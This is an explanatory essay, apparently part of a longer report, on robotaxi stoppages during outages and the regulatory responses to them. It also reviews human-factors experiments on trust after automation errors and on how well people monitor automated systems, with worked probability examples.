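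William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed human confirmation to proceed. Whether he is right depends mainly on how often an agent's answer changes what the car does. If agents almost always approve, confirmation adds delay and little safety, but if they stop one crossing in a hundred, it could prevent 70 mistakes in 7,000 crossings. Waymo's decision to cut requests during blackouts suggests that it now considers many of them unnecessary. But agents approved an unknown number of the 7,000 crossings, so the total doesn't show how well the cars would have managed alone.

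The harm from waiting also depends on how many other cars are waiting. Drivers can steer around one stopped car, but several at the same junction can block an ambulance. Each car's decision to wait depends only on its own crossing, so a rule that is sensible for one car can work badly when 800 follow it. The company can see the whole fleet, and it could limit how long a car may wait in a traffic lane before pulling over or proceeding slowly, as at a four-way stop.

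The safety of a stop also depends on where the car stops. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes how some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. Several drivers reportedly ran into the back of them. Stopping in a fast lane puts the passengers and everyone behind them in new danger, so it is hard to defend as the safe choice unless the car physically cannot go further.

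On balance, stopping is a good response to uncertainty in a single car if the stop is short, but a poor one if the car stays in a live lane indefinitely. A company that runs hundreds of cars should expect to need a better response than that.

### How regulators responded

When the CPUC questioned Waymo in January 2026, the company at first claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential, then published them voluntarily on 30 January. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where stops happen and how long they last. The duration data would be especially useful because the published figures do not distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one.

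A California law from 2024 required companies, by 1 July 2026, to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. That standard is demanding for a company that had kept a dispatcher on the line for 53 minutes. Meeting it in a blackout would require hotline staff who remain available when requests from cars surge.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which also issues permits, said after the blackout that it was drafting rules on remote drivers. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). That order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 and was unrelated to the blackout. U.S. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. His office announced that he had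 asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on legislation.

China appears to have acted more forcefully. It stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars after the Wuhan outage, and three agencies told local governments to review their programmes, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Baidu's Wuhan service was still suspended on 9 July, with most of its cars parked under covers.

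A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to handle the situation with its own onboard system when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. That would cover the lost connection reported in Wuhan. It should also cover the San Francisco stoppages if regulators count an answer that comes too late as a failure of remote assistance.

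## Experiments on trust after an automation error

When an automated system returns to service after a failure, its users must decide how much to rely on it. Psychologists have studied this decision in simulators since at least the early 1990s. Participants typically work with an automated aid that makes errors planned by the researchers, and they rate their trust in it as they go. Trust usually falls soon after an error and recovers if the aid then works well. Researchers cannot tell from trust ratings alone whether the fall was too large, because that depends on what the error revealed about the aid.

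### A simulated pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the founding experiments in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults that made the plant deliver something other than the setting the operator had chosen. With a 20% fault, for example, a setting of 50 might produce 40 or 60. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10, and Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restated it for the US Air Force:

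$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

T is trust, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for average faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The subscript t marks the current trial and t−1 the one before.

Suppose a 35% fault lasts for one trial and cuts performance by 20 points. By the equation, trust drops 4.2 points in that trial. It is still about 1 point below normal one trial later, and 0.3 points below three trials later. If the fault persists, trust levels off about 6.4 points below normal, with two thirds of that loss in the first faulty trial. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also reported that the effects of temporary and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

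Trust only partly determined whether people used the automation. In Lee's second experiment, a model combining trust, confidence in one's own manual control and individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. An operator who distrusts a controller may sensibly keep using it if they expect to do worse by hand. Lee also found that operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, so a fall in trust can restore some of the checking they had stopped doing out of complacency.

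The exact numbers deserve some caution. According to Raeth and Reising, the participants were inexperienced, and the simulation ran much more slowly than a military flight. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a related 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, also on a simulated pasteurisation plant. The data from that attempt, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), did not match the original pattern. This is a reason to treat the coefficients in Lee and Moray's equation as a description of one group of people at one task, though it doesn't refute the equation.

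### Expecting a nearly perfect aid

How far trust falls after an error depends partly on what people expected beforehand. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an army base, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, and an automated aid gave its own judgment. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

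A common interpretation is that people expect automation, but not other people, to be close to perfect. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, summarise earlier research in which high expectations led to a steeper loss of trust after an error by automation than after one by a person.

Perfection is a poor standard for judging an aid because the alternative is seldom perfect. Suppose an aid is right on 90 slides out of 100, and a person working alone is right on 80. If he expected no errors, he will see the aid fail ten times and may conclude that it is broken. But if he then ignores it altogether, he will make ten more errors than if he had followed it every time. People should decide how much to rely on an aid by comparing its accuracy with their own, which is hard to do when they notice the aid's errors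 more readily than their own.

There is some evidence that people do track actual performance. In *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), de Visser, Beatty and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 21 people watching four algorithms judge which way an arrow pointed. The researchers described two algorithms as the work of top programmers and two as the work of poor ones. In each pair, one algorithm was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. A brain response associated with becoming aware of an error differed between the reliable and unreliable algorithms and correlated with the participants' trust ratings. The sample was small, and the participants could see for themselves whether each answer was right, which operators often cannot.

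### Errors that look easy to avoid

An error on an easy task can reduce trust more than an error on a hard one. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. In their first study, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and their overall performance was worse.

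This is nearly the opposite of what would have helped them, because an aid that missed only easy targets was a good guide to the difficult ones, where people most needed help. A second study found the same pattern when it compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that erred on both easy and difficult ones.

The participants' reasoning was still understandable. A person who fails at an easy task will usually fail at a harder one of the same kind, so the easy failure is good evidence of general incompetence. This inference is unreliable for machines because the tasks that are difficult for a program can be quite different from those that are difficult for a person. The flight-plan program at NATS, for example, had handled millions of routes, yet it confused two waypoints that no air traffic controller would have mixed up.

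How easily people notice an error probably matters too. Someone who can see the target knows at once that the aid has missed it, but a miss on a difficult trial may go unnoticed. Suppose one aid makes ten errors on easy trials and another makes ten on difficult trials, and people notice nine of the first aid's errors but only three of the second's. The first aid will seem three times as unreliable, although both made the same number of errors. Operators can correct for this only if someone tells them how often the aid is right on the cases they can't judge themselves.

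### False alarms and misses

A warning system can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is wrong (a miss). After many false alarms, people tend to respond to the alarm slowly or ignore it. After misses, they stop treating silence as a sign that all is well and spend more time checking the instruments themselves. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, studied both kinds of error in a simulation of agricultural work. He found that people relied on the aid differently depending on the type of error, and that recent errors lowered trust more than older ones.

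False alarms are hard to avoid when real hazards are rare. Suppose a system makes 100,000 checks, and a hazard is present in 100 of them. Even if the alarm catches 99 of the hazards and sounds falsely in only 1% of the 99,900 safe cases, it gives 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its 1,098 alarms are genuine. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive. If it then caught 90 hazards and sounded falsely in 0.1% of the safe cases, nearly half of its alarms would be genuine, but it would miss nine more hazards. Uber and Ford made this kind of compromise when they limited how their cars responded to possible obstacles.

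An operator who learns to ignore alarms may be acting reasonably on average but still be badly prepared for a real one. For example, the crews who doubted the stall warning on flights before flight 447 came to no harm.

Research on alerting systems has generally found that false alarms disrupt people's work with automation more than misses do. Madhavan and her colleagues found that both had similar effects. The difference in findings may come from the task. In a visual search, a person can see an easy target that the aid has missed, so the miss is as obvious as a false alarm. An operator who depends on the warning to know about a hazard may learn of a miss only from the damage, if at all. His trust stays high as long as he doesn't know about the miss.

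### Forty drivers and a swerving car

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tracked trust more closely than most earlier studies. They put 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving into a simulator with conditional automation. Such automation lets the driver do something else, but the driver must take over when the car asks and must notice certain failures without being asked. The participants could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove along 33 km of motorway. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes.

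A researcher asked drivers over the intercom eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the drivers looked, and the simulator counted how often they took over.

The first drive was in sunshine, with highly reliable automation. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers told participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount.

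| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the drivers changed their behaviour as well as their ratings. But the second drive combined bad weather, money at stake and slightly worse steering, so it is unclear which of these the drivers were responding to. If it was mainly the steering, they were reacting to small errors more than to risk.

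The failures came in the third drive, when the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For 20 of the drivers this happened early, at 4.3 and 9.4 km, and for the other 20 it happened late, at 21.6 and 26.7 km. At the speed limit of 130 km/h, the first swerve came after about two minutes in the early group and ten minutes in the late group.

Trust fell by an average of 30.9% in the early group and 34.6% in the late group, relative to each driver's rating just before the failure, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.629). Ebinger and colleagues had expected early failures to reduce trust more, reasoning that drivers with more experience of the system would understand a failure better.

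The difference between the two groups of 20 was not significant, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of timing in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 12 percentage points more for early failures to 19 more for late ones, so a very large effect is unlikely.

The researchers tested recovery only in the early group, which had about 11 minutes left after the second swerve, compared with about 3 in the late group. Trust began to rise significantly around the rating taken 10 seconds after that swerve ended and kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Ebinger and colleagues describe the recovery as complete. Drivers looked at the road more as soon as the failure began, but they returned to their videos about as quickly and were monitoring no more at the end of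 the drive than at the start.

### The claim that first failures do lasting damage

The evidence conflicts on whether a failure early in someone's experience of a system does particular harm to trust, as it might if first impressions are hard to change. Ebinger and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which late failures did more damage and another in which early failures did, and they suspect that both results came from how the researchers measured trust.

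An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose trust starts at 6, drops to 4 after a failure and then regains half a point at each rating until it is back at 6. The fall and the recovery are the same no matter when the failure happens.

| | Ratings | Average | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure | 6, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Late failure | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

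Ebinger and colleagues compared the trust rating just before a failure with the one just after it, which avoids two biases. Averaging the ratings across a session makes early failures look worse, because all the low ratings during recovery are included, while a questionnaire at the end makes late failures look much worse, because trust has had no time to recover.

Their result is evidence against lasting damage to trust from an early failure, at least over 15 minutes. So is Lee and Moray's equation, in which the effect of a temporary fault fades within a few trials. But the experiment was a mild test of the claim. The drivers had already spent half an hour with the simulator's automation, including a drive in which it steered imperfectly. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, which may have helped them judge each version afresh or may only have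 taught them that versions vary. The car did no damage when it swerved. Participants in a study also have little choice about continuing, whereas a car owner can switch the system off after one alarming experience in the first week and never get the good experiences that could restore trust.

### When a large fall in trust is justified

Whether an operator is overreacting to an error depends on whether the error is isolated or a sign of a fault that will cause more errors.

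Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has developed a fault. A healthy system gives a wrong output 0.1% of the time, and a faulty one 20% of the time. The operator sees one wrong output. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after its effect has been observed, the chance of a fault is now

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.20}{0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.00200}{0.00299} \approx 67\%$$

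One error has raised the probability of a fault from 1% to 67%, because a faulty system is 200 times as likely to produce an error. The chance that the next output will be wrong rises from 0.3% to 13.4%, so an operator whose trust collapsed at this point would be interpreting the evidence correctly.

The same reasoning determines how quickly operators are justified in regaining trust. If a fault would persist, each correct output after the error makes it less likely that the system has one.

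| | Chance of a fault | Chance that the next output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 1% | 0.3% |
| Just after the error | 67% | 13.4% |
| After 15 correct outputs in a row | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| After 24 correct outputs in a row | 1% | 0.3% |

Suppose it takes one minute to check an output, and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above one in 60, or 1.7%. The operator should check no outputs before the error, check every output after it, and stop checking after 15 correct outputs in a row. A fault that causes errors less often takes longer to rule out. If the faulty system erred only 2% of the time, one error would raise the chance of a fault to only 17%, but it would take about 156 correct outputs to bring it back down to 1%.

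By this standard, the drivers in Ebinger's experiment may have returned to their videos too soon, since nobody had explained the swerves or repaired anything. Ten minutes of good driving is strong evidence that the fault has gone if it would normally appear every minute or two, but not if it appears once an hour. Ebinger and colleagues treat slow recovery of trust mainly as a drawback, because drivers lose the benefits of automation in the meantime. That loss seems acceptable when a car has twice left its lane for no known reason.

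The consequences of being wrong also matter. Victor Riley, whose experiments Raeth and Reising drew on, argued that a pilot who can do a task by hand will turn failing automation off quickly and turn it back on more slowly. Turning it back on too early could do great harm, while the pilot loses little by waiting.

Isolated errors call for a much smaller response. If an operator knows that a system errs once in 1,000 uses, and that each error is independent of the others, then an error after 999 successes is roughly what he should have expected and should not change his trust at all. If he doesn't know the error rate, he can estimate it with a simple formula that adds one error and one success to the record:

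$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{uses} + 2}$$

After 999 successes, the estimated failure rate is 0.1%, and one error raises it to 0.2%. After only 9 successes, it is 9.1%, and one error raises it to 16.7%. By this reasoning, an early error should reduce trust more than a late one, because a short record is weak evidence of reliability. Ebinger's drivers showed no such difference, but the early and late failures in that study were only about eight minutes apart.

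The record of 999 successes is reassuring only if nothing relevant has changed. It almost certainly rules out a fault that caused errors 20% of the time throughout, but not one that began yesterday. A software update, such as the 2021 rewrite of the British flight-plan program, can therefore make a long record nearly useless as evidence of how reliable the system is today.

An operator also has to decide how far distrust should spread. In Muir and Moray's original results, distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. This is sensible if the two functions share parts or software. But the same pattern can mislead operators who don't know what is shared. For example, after one computer fails, they may keep trusting another in a separate room that runs the same program.

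### AI advice that is inconsistent or confidently wrong

An AI system that answers questions gives its users two kinds of evidence about its reliability that the pasteurisation plant did not. It may answer the same question differently the second time, much as AI agents can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. It may also give a wrong answer confidently. None of the experiments above used such a system, but the same arithmetic shows how much each kind of evidence should reduce a user's trust.

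Inconsistent answers reveal errors even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. Suppose a user asks 100 factual questions twice each and gets conflicting answers to 20 of them. At least one answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers (10%) are wrong. The conflicts also show the user which questions to check. Consistent answers don't show that a system is right, because it can repeat the same wrong answer every time without the user noticing.

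How far users should lower their trust after a confident error depends on whether the system's stated confidence has been reliable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the stated confidence is unreliable. Answers given as "99% sure" are wrong 1% of the time if it is reliable and 20% of the time if it is not. A single wrong answer at that level raises the probability that it is unreliable from 10% to 69%. If the system had claimed to be only 60% sure, and such answers were wrong 40% of the time with reliable confidence and 50% with unreliable confidence, the same mistake would raise the probability only to 12%.

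A user can reasonably be much more troubled by a confident error than by a tentative one. After a confident error, he mainly loses the ability to use the system's confidence to decide which answers to check. He may still find the answers useful where he can easily verify them.

### Whether explanations restore the right amount of trust

In the Fort Sill studies, telling people why the aid might err raised their trust in it and prevented the general distrust that otherwise followed its errors. This is useful if the aid is good, but a plausible explanation could also raise trust in a poor aid, because it doesn't show how often the aid errs.

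An explanation helps more if it tells operators where the errors occur. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time in rain and 0.1% of the time in dry weather, and it rains 10% of the time. Its overall error rate is about 2.1%. An operator who knows only that figure has to check every output or accept some errors at random. An operator who knows about the rain can check only the outputs produced in rain, a tenth of the total, and cover 96% of the errors. Based on their experiments, Madhavan and her colleagues similarly recommended giving operators specific information about what the automation can't do.

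An apology alone does not change the probability of another error, so any trust it restores would be hard to justify. A diagnosis or repair that comes with the apology is a reason to trust the system more.

Understanding seems to matter a good deal to trust outside the laboratory. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers for 90 minutes each in four British control centres and asked them about their trust in software that sets routes for trains. Laboratory studies had usually found that reliability and competence influenced trust most, but for the signallers the most important influence was understanding what the automation was doing and why. Reliability may have mattered less because the software was already very reliable and its reliability varied little. The study compared people at one point in their careers and did not follow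 them through a failure, so it can't show that a better explanation would repair trust after one.

Loss of trust can also make people less willing to help the automation. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 54 people play a computer game in which they and a virtual robot moved boxes out of a house, including some too heavy for one of them to carry alone. Everyone played twice, and for half of them the robot failed in the second game. Those participants came to trust and like the robot less, and they became less dependable partners themselves. Some of this may have been good strategy, since a player who expects the robot to drop things does better to carry the light boxes alone. But robotaxis that need answers from remote workers could be left waiting longer if staff became slower to respond to a system that had failed before.

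When the railway signallers doubted the route-setting software, they rarely turned it off entirely, and generally did so only during extreme disruption. More often they set a particular route themselves before the software could, or disabled it on one section of track and let it run the rest. Many laboratory experiments offer only a choice between automatic and manual control, so they cannot detect distrust of only part of a system's work. Operators who have learned where a system fails need controls that let them take over that part of the work and leave the rest to the automation.

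## Experiments on how well people monitor automation

An operator whose trust in a system matches its reliability can still miss a failure. Since the 1960s, researchers have made simulated automation fail to test how well students, pilots and plant operators notice. The results partly support Bainbridge's view that people are unsuited to monitoring automation for failures. People notice most failures when monitoring is their only task and failures come every few minutes, but far fewer when they have other work to do.

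### Watching compared with controlling

In *The Internal Model* (1978), Kessel and Wickens tested whether people notice a fault sooner when they control a system by hand than when they watch an autopilot control it. Eighteen students saw a cursor that was supposed to follow a moving target on a screen. Some steered the cursor with a joystick, and others watched an autopilot steer it. The researchers changed how the cursor responded about five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial. The stick went from controlling a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration to controlling almost only its acceleration, which made the cursor harder to keep steady. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed a change.

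Counting correct responses would not have been enough, because someone who pulls the trigger constantly catches every fault. Kessel and Wickens therefore used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell a fault from normal running from their readiness to report one. It compares the share of faults caught with the rate of false alarms and gives an accuracy score, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. They then combined accuracy with speed:

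$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{response time in seconds}$$

For example, an accuracy of 0.95 and a response time of 3 seconds would give a score of 6.5. The students who steered by hand were faster and more accurate than those who watched.

After three days, some of the students swapped jobs. Those who had steered first became better monitors than people who had started out monitoring. A control group that monitored on all six days did no better in the second half than in the first. Experience of monitoring gave people who later steered only a small advantage, which was not statistically significant and disappeared by the second day of testing. The groups were small and the task was simple, but the result supports Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand. The journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and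 Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), concluded that monitors with manual experience rely on different cues.

Why steering helped is less clear. A person holding the stick can feel how much correction the system needs, and can also test the system with a small movement. Kessel and Wickens favoured the first explanation. But when they removed the stick's resistance in a follow-up, detection did not get worse, according to *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's 2019 review of this research. This suggests that being able to test the system mattered more, although the follow-up did not measure that separately.

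Steering by hand doesn't always help people detect failures. In a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator with no visibility. According to Gawron, the pilots took longer to detect a failure in an axis they were controlling themselves, and those were the only failures they missed. Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps if doing so provides useful cues and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them. This seems right, since landing blind in gusting wind takes much more attention than following a dot.

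How well people detect a failure also depends on how visible it is. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron also reviews, the autopilot failed during final approach. Sometimes it steered the aircraft slowly off course, and pilots missed 5 of 216 such failures. At other times it stopped controlling the aircraft, which looks much like normal operation when no correction is needed, and pilots missed 39 of 216. Without a caution light, pilots took an average of 7 seconds to detect the steering failures and 16 seconds to detect the others.

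### Watching gauges while doing other work

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three simulated flight tasks at once. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges, a task that was mostly automated.

A pointer moved away from the centre of its gauge sixteen times in every ten minutes. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice it and press a key. If the participant didn't respond in time, the computer reset the gauge. These were silent failures, and participants who missed one had little chance of finding out.

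For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups began at a similar level, but from the second block onwards the variable group caught significantly more of the automation's failures. The variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

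Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people monitored automation in two experiments. When people had other tasks to do as well, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This result counts against Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible, at least for half-hour sessions with a failure every few minutes.

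In a related study that Gawron summarises, people who did the gauge task by hand alongside the other two tasks caught 70% of the malfunctions. With automation monitoring the gauges, they caught fewer than 40% of the malfunctions it missed. Expertise may have helped, but pilots still caught fewer than 60%.

A simple model shows why other tasks matter so much. People can look at only one part of the screen at a time. Suppose each malfunction lasts ten seconds and any glance at the gauges during that time reveals it. Someone who glances every 12.5 seconds will catch 80% of malfunctions, and someone who glances every 25 seconds will catch 40%, even if both stay awake and keep trying.

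Looking at the gauges less often could be sensible if participants used the time for something more useful. The researchers had told them to focus on steering and fuel, which almost amounted to telling them to neglect the gauges somewhat. Two results suggest that the constant group neglected the gauges more than it needed to. The variable group caught more failures without steering or managing fuel significantly worse, so looking more often seems to have done little harm to those tasks. And people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching them than people whose automation missed two, although they had much more reason to look. The second comparison involved very few people, however, and in another experiment that Gawron describes, detection did fall as reliability rose.

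Complacency does little damage while the automation works. Suppose the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and a person catches 80% of the rest. Together they catch 97.5%. If the person catches only 40% of the rest, the total falls to 92.5%, a drop that a manager could easily overlook. But if the automation then stops completely and the person does no better than before, the total is 40% instead of 80%, and a weakness that was already there becomes obvious.

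Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. Those who scored high for complacency did worse at monitoring. They also did worse at a tracking task they did entirely by hand, so the questionnaire may partly measure general attentiveness, and it would be premature to select operators with it.

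### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Failures in these experiments came every few minutes or even every 30 seconds. Real automation may run for months without a failure, and human monitors then have the same problem with false alarms as warning systems. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal checks, which would be excellent performance in most laboratories. If failures occur once in 10,000 checks, a million checks would give 90 true alarms and about 20,000 false ones, so about 0.45% of the alarms would be genuine. At one check a minute in a 40-hour week, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every 50 minutes and encounter a real failure about once a month.

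As with warning systems, cutting false alarms means missing more failures, and signal detection theory can estimate how many. The table assumes that the variation in evidence from check to check follows a bell curve, with the same spread for normal checks and failures. The monitor's ability to tell the two apart is the same in every row.

| False alarms per normal check | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms in a million checks | Share of alarms that are genuine |
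|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | About 20,000 | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 60 | About 1,000 | 6% |
| 0.0023% | 23 | 23 | 50% |

A monitor who wants half of their calls for help to be correct will miss 77 out of 100 failures, even with no fatigue, boredom or complacency. Colleagues who complain about false alarms therefore push the monitor towards missing failures, whether they realise it or not.

The best threshold depends on the consequences of missed failures and false alarms. In the first row, the monitor raises about 222 false alarms for every failure it catches. That is worthwhile if catching one failure saves a crew's lives and each false alarm takes a minute's work, but probably not if each false alarm shuts down a power station. Whoever sets the threshold should weigh these consequences openly, since otherwise each operator will privately choose their own threshold.

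People monitoring automation also get tired and bored, which makes them more likely to miss failures. Psychologists call the drop in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement, and have found it in work such as train operation and industrial process control. Gawron notes that a higher rate of signals improves detection in vigilance studies, so an experiment with a failure every five minutes probably overestimates how well people would detect failures that happen once a month.

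Part of the remedy is to pool data from many operators. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend adding a slower layer of oversight, in which specialists review combined data over days or weeks. In the example above, each operator meets one failure a month, but someone reviewing the records of 100 operators would see about 24 a week, if the records captured them all. A reviewer cannot stop a failure in progress, but can find out which conditions produce failures and tell operators when to watch more closely.

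### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is the prediction that when automation does more of the work, people will do better while it functions and worse when it fails. Christopher Wickens, who had run the joystick experiments with Kessel, chose the name because a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but performance during failures and situation awareness (people's grasp of what was going on) got worse. The harm seemed most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions.

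Gawron reviews an experiment in which Kerstholt and Passenier had 30 maritime students diagnose faults in ships' systems with one of two aids. One aid required the student to enter readings from the affected subsystems, and the other did the whole diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students took more incorrect actions with the automatic aid. After the researchers removed the aids, students who had used the aid that required readings approached problems in a more structured way.

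Because of this effect, designers cannot judge automation by its normal performance alone, much as Bush and colleagues argued about brittle systems in general. The effect is also a reason to leave some decisions to people even when a machine could make them.

### The nuclear crews who did not show it

In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning published an experiment in which they did not find the lumberjack effect. Eight crews of professional nuclear operators worked in a realistic control-room simulator, using procedures with four different degrees of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenarios in a 2024 reply to critics. Each began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The same valve became a problem again after a disturbance in the plant, and then again after an automatic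 reactor shutdown. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

More automation did not significantly change the crews' response times or performance. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The rise was significant (p = 0.01) and accounted for 30% of the variation in scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was so far no reliable pattern in realistic, complex work. Wickens and colleagues objected in 2020, as did Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, in 2024.

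Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve had failed, not the automation. This objection seems weak because the crew still lost the automation's help. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out that operators count anything that takes away the automation's support as a failure of the automation. A better objection is that the failure may have been too easy to see. The automated procedure could not continue, whereas Parasuraman's participants had a green light that indicated all was well. A valve also stuck in all four scenarios, so after the first the crews had reason to expect it. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the solution was far from obvious and that some crews never found it.

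The nuclear crews also had years of training, written procedures and colleagues beside them, whereas much of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students or other novices doing simplified tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore think that results from simple laboratory tasks transfer poorly to control rooms. Supporters of the effect answer that many automation accidents have involved experienced professionals. Those accidents show that experts can fail in this way, but the failure rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody compiles a list of the flights on which a crew noticed the problem and carried on.

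The statistical dispute is mainly about what a non-significant result means. An experiment with eight crews can easily miss a real effect. By a rough calculation, it would detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions only about 23% of the time. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge that the original test may have been weak, but they point to a reanalysis that added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). They put its statistical power at 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of an assumed size. The reanalysis could still have missed a smaller effect, but it makes a large one much less likely.

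The finding on situation awareness is harder to rely on. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Endsley objected that operators may have worked out what had happened by then. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the valve problem recurred throughout, so operators were using current knowledge, and that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control. Both points are fair, but ratings made after a scenario cannot show what a crew understood in the first minute after the valve stuck, when understanding would have helped most.

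The underlying disagreement is about what sort of claim the lumberjack effect is. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, which a realistic experiment can contradict. Its defenders treat it as a tendency that depends on the task, the display and the operator's other work. The second view fits the evidence better, since Parasuraman's own participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do. But a tendency with many exceptions is of little use to a designer who doesn't know which exceptions apply. The nuclear study is a good reason not to assume the effect occurs in every control room, though the study is too small to rule the effect out there.

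### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what experimenters should mean by a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), they argued that the usual definitions were either too narrow or too broad, and proposed a taxonomy. In their 2024 reply, they illustrated the taxonomy with aviation cases that the researcher Randall Mumaw had collected.

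| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function | Icing removes reliable speed readings (Midwest Express 490) |
| Systemic automation failure | Parts of the system interact badly, or the automation works as designed in the wrong conditions | An automatic system hides a failed component (Air Transat 236) |
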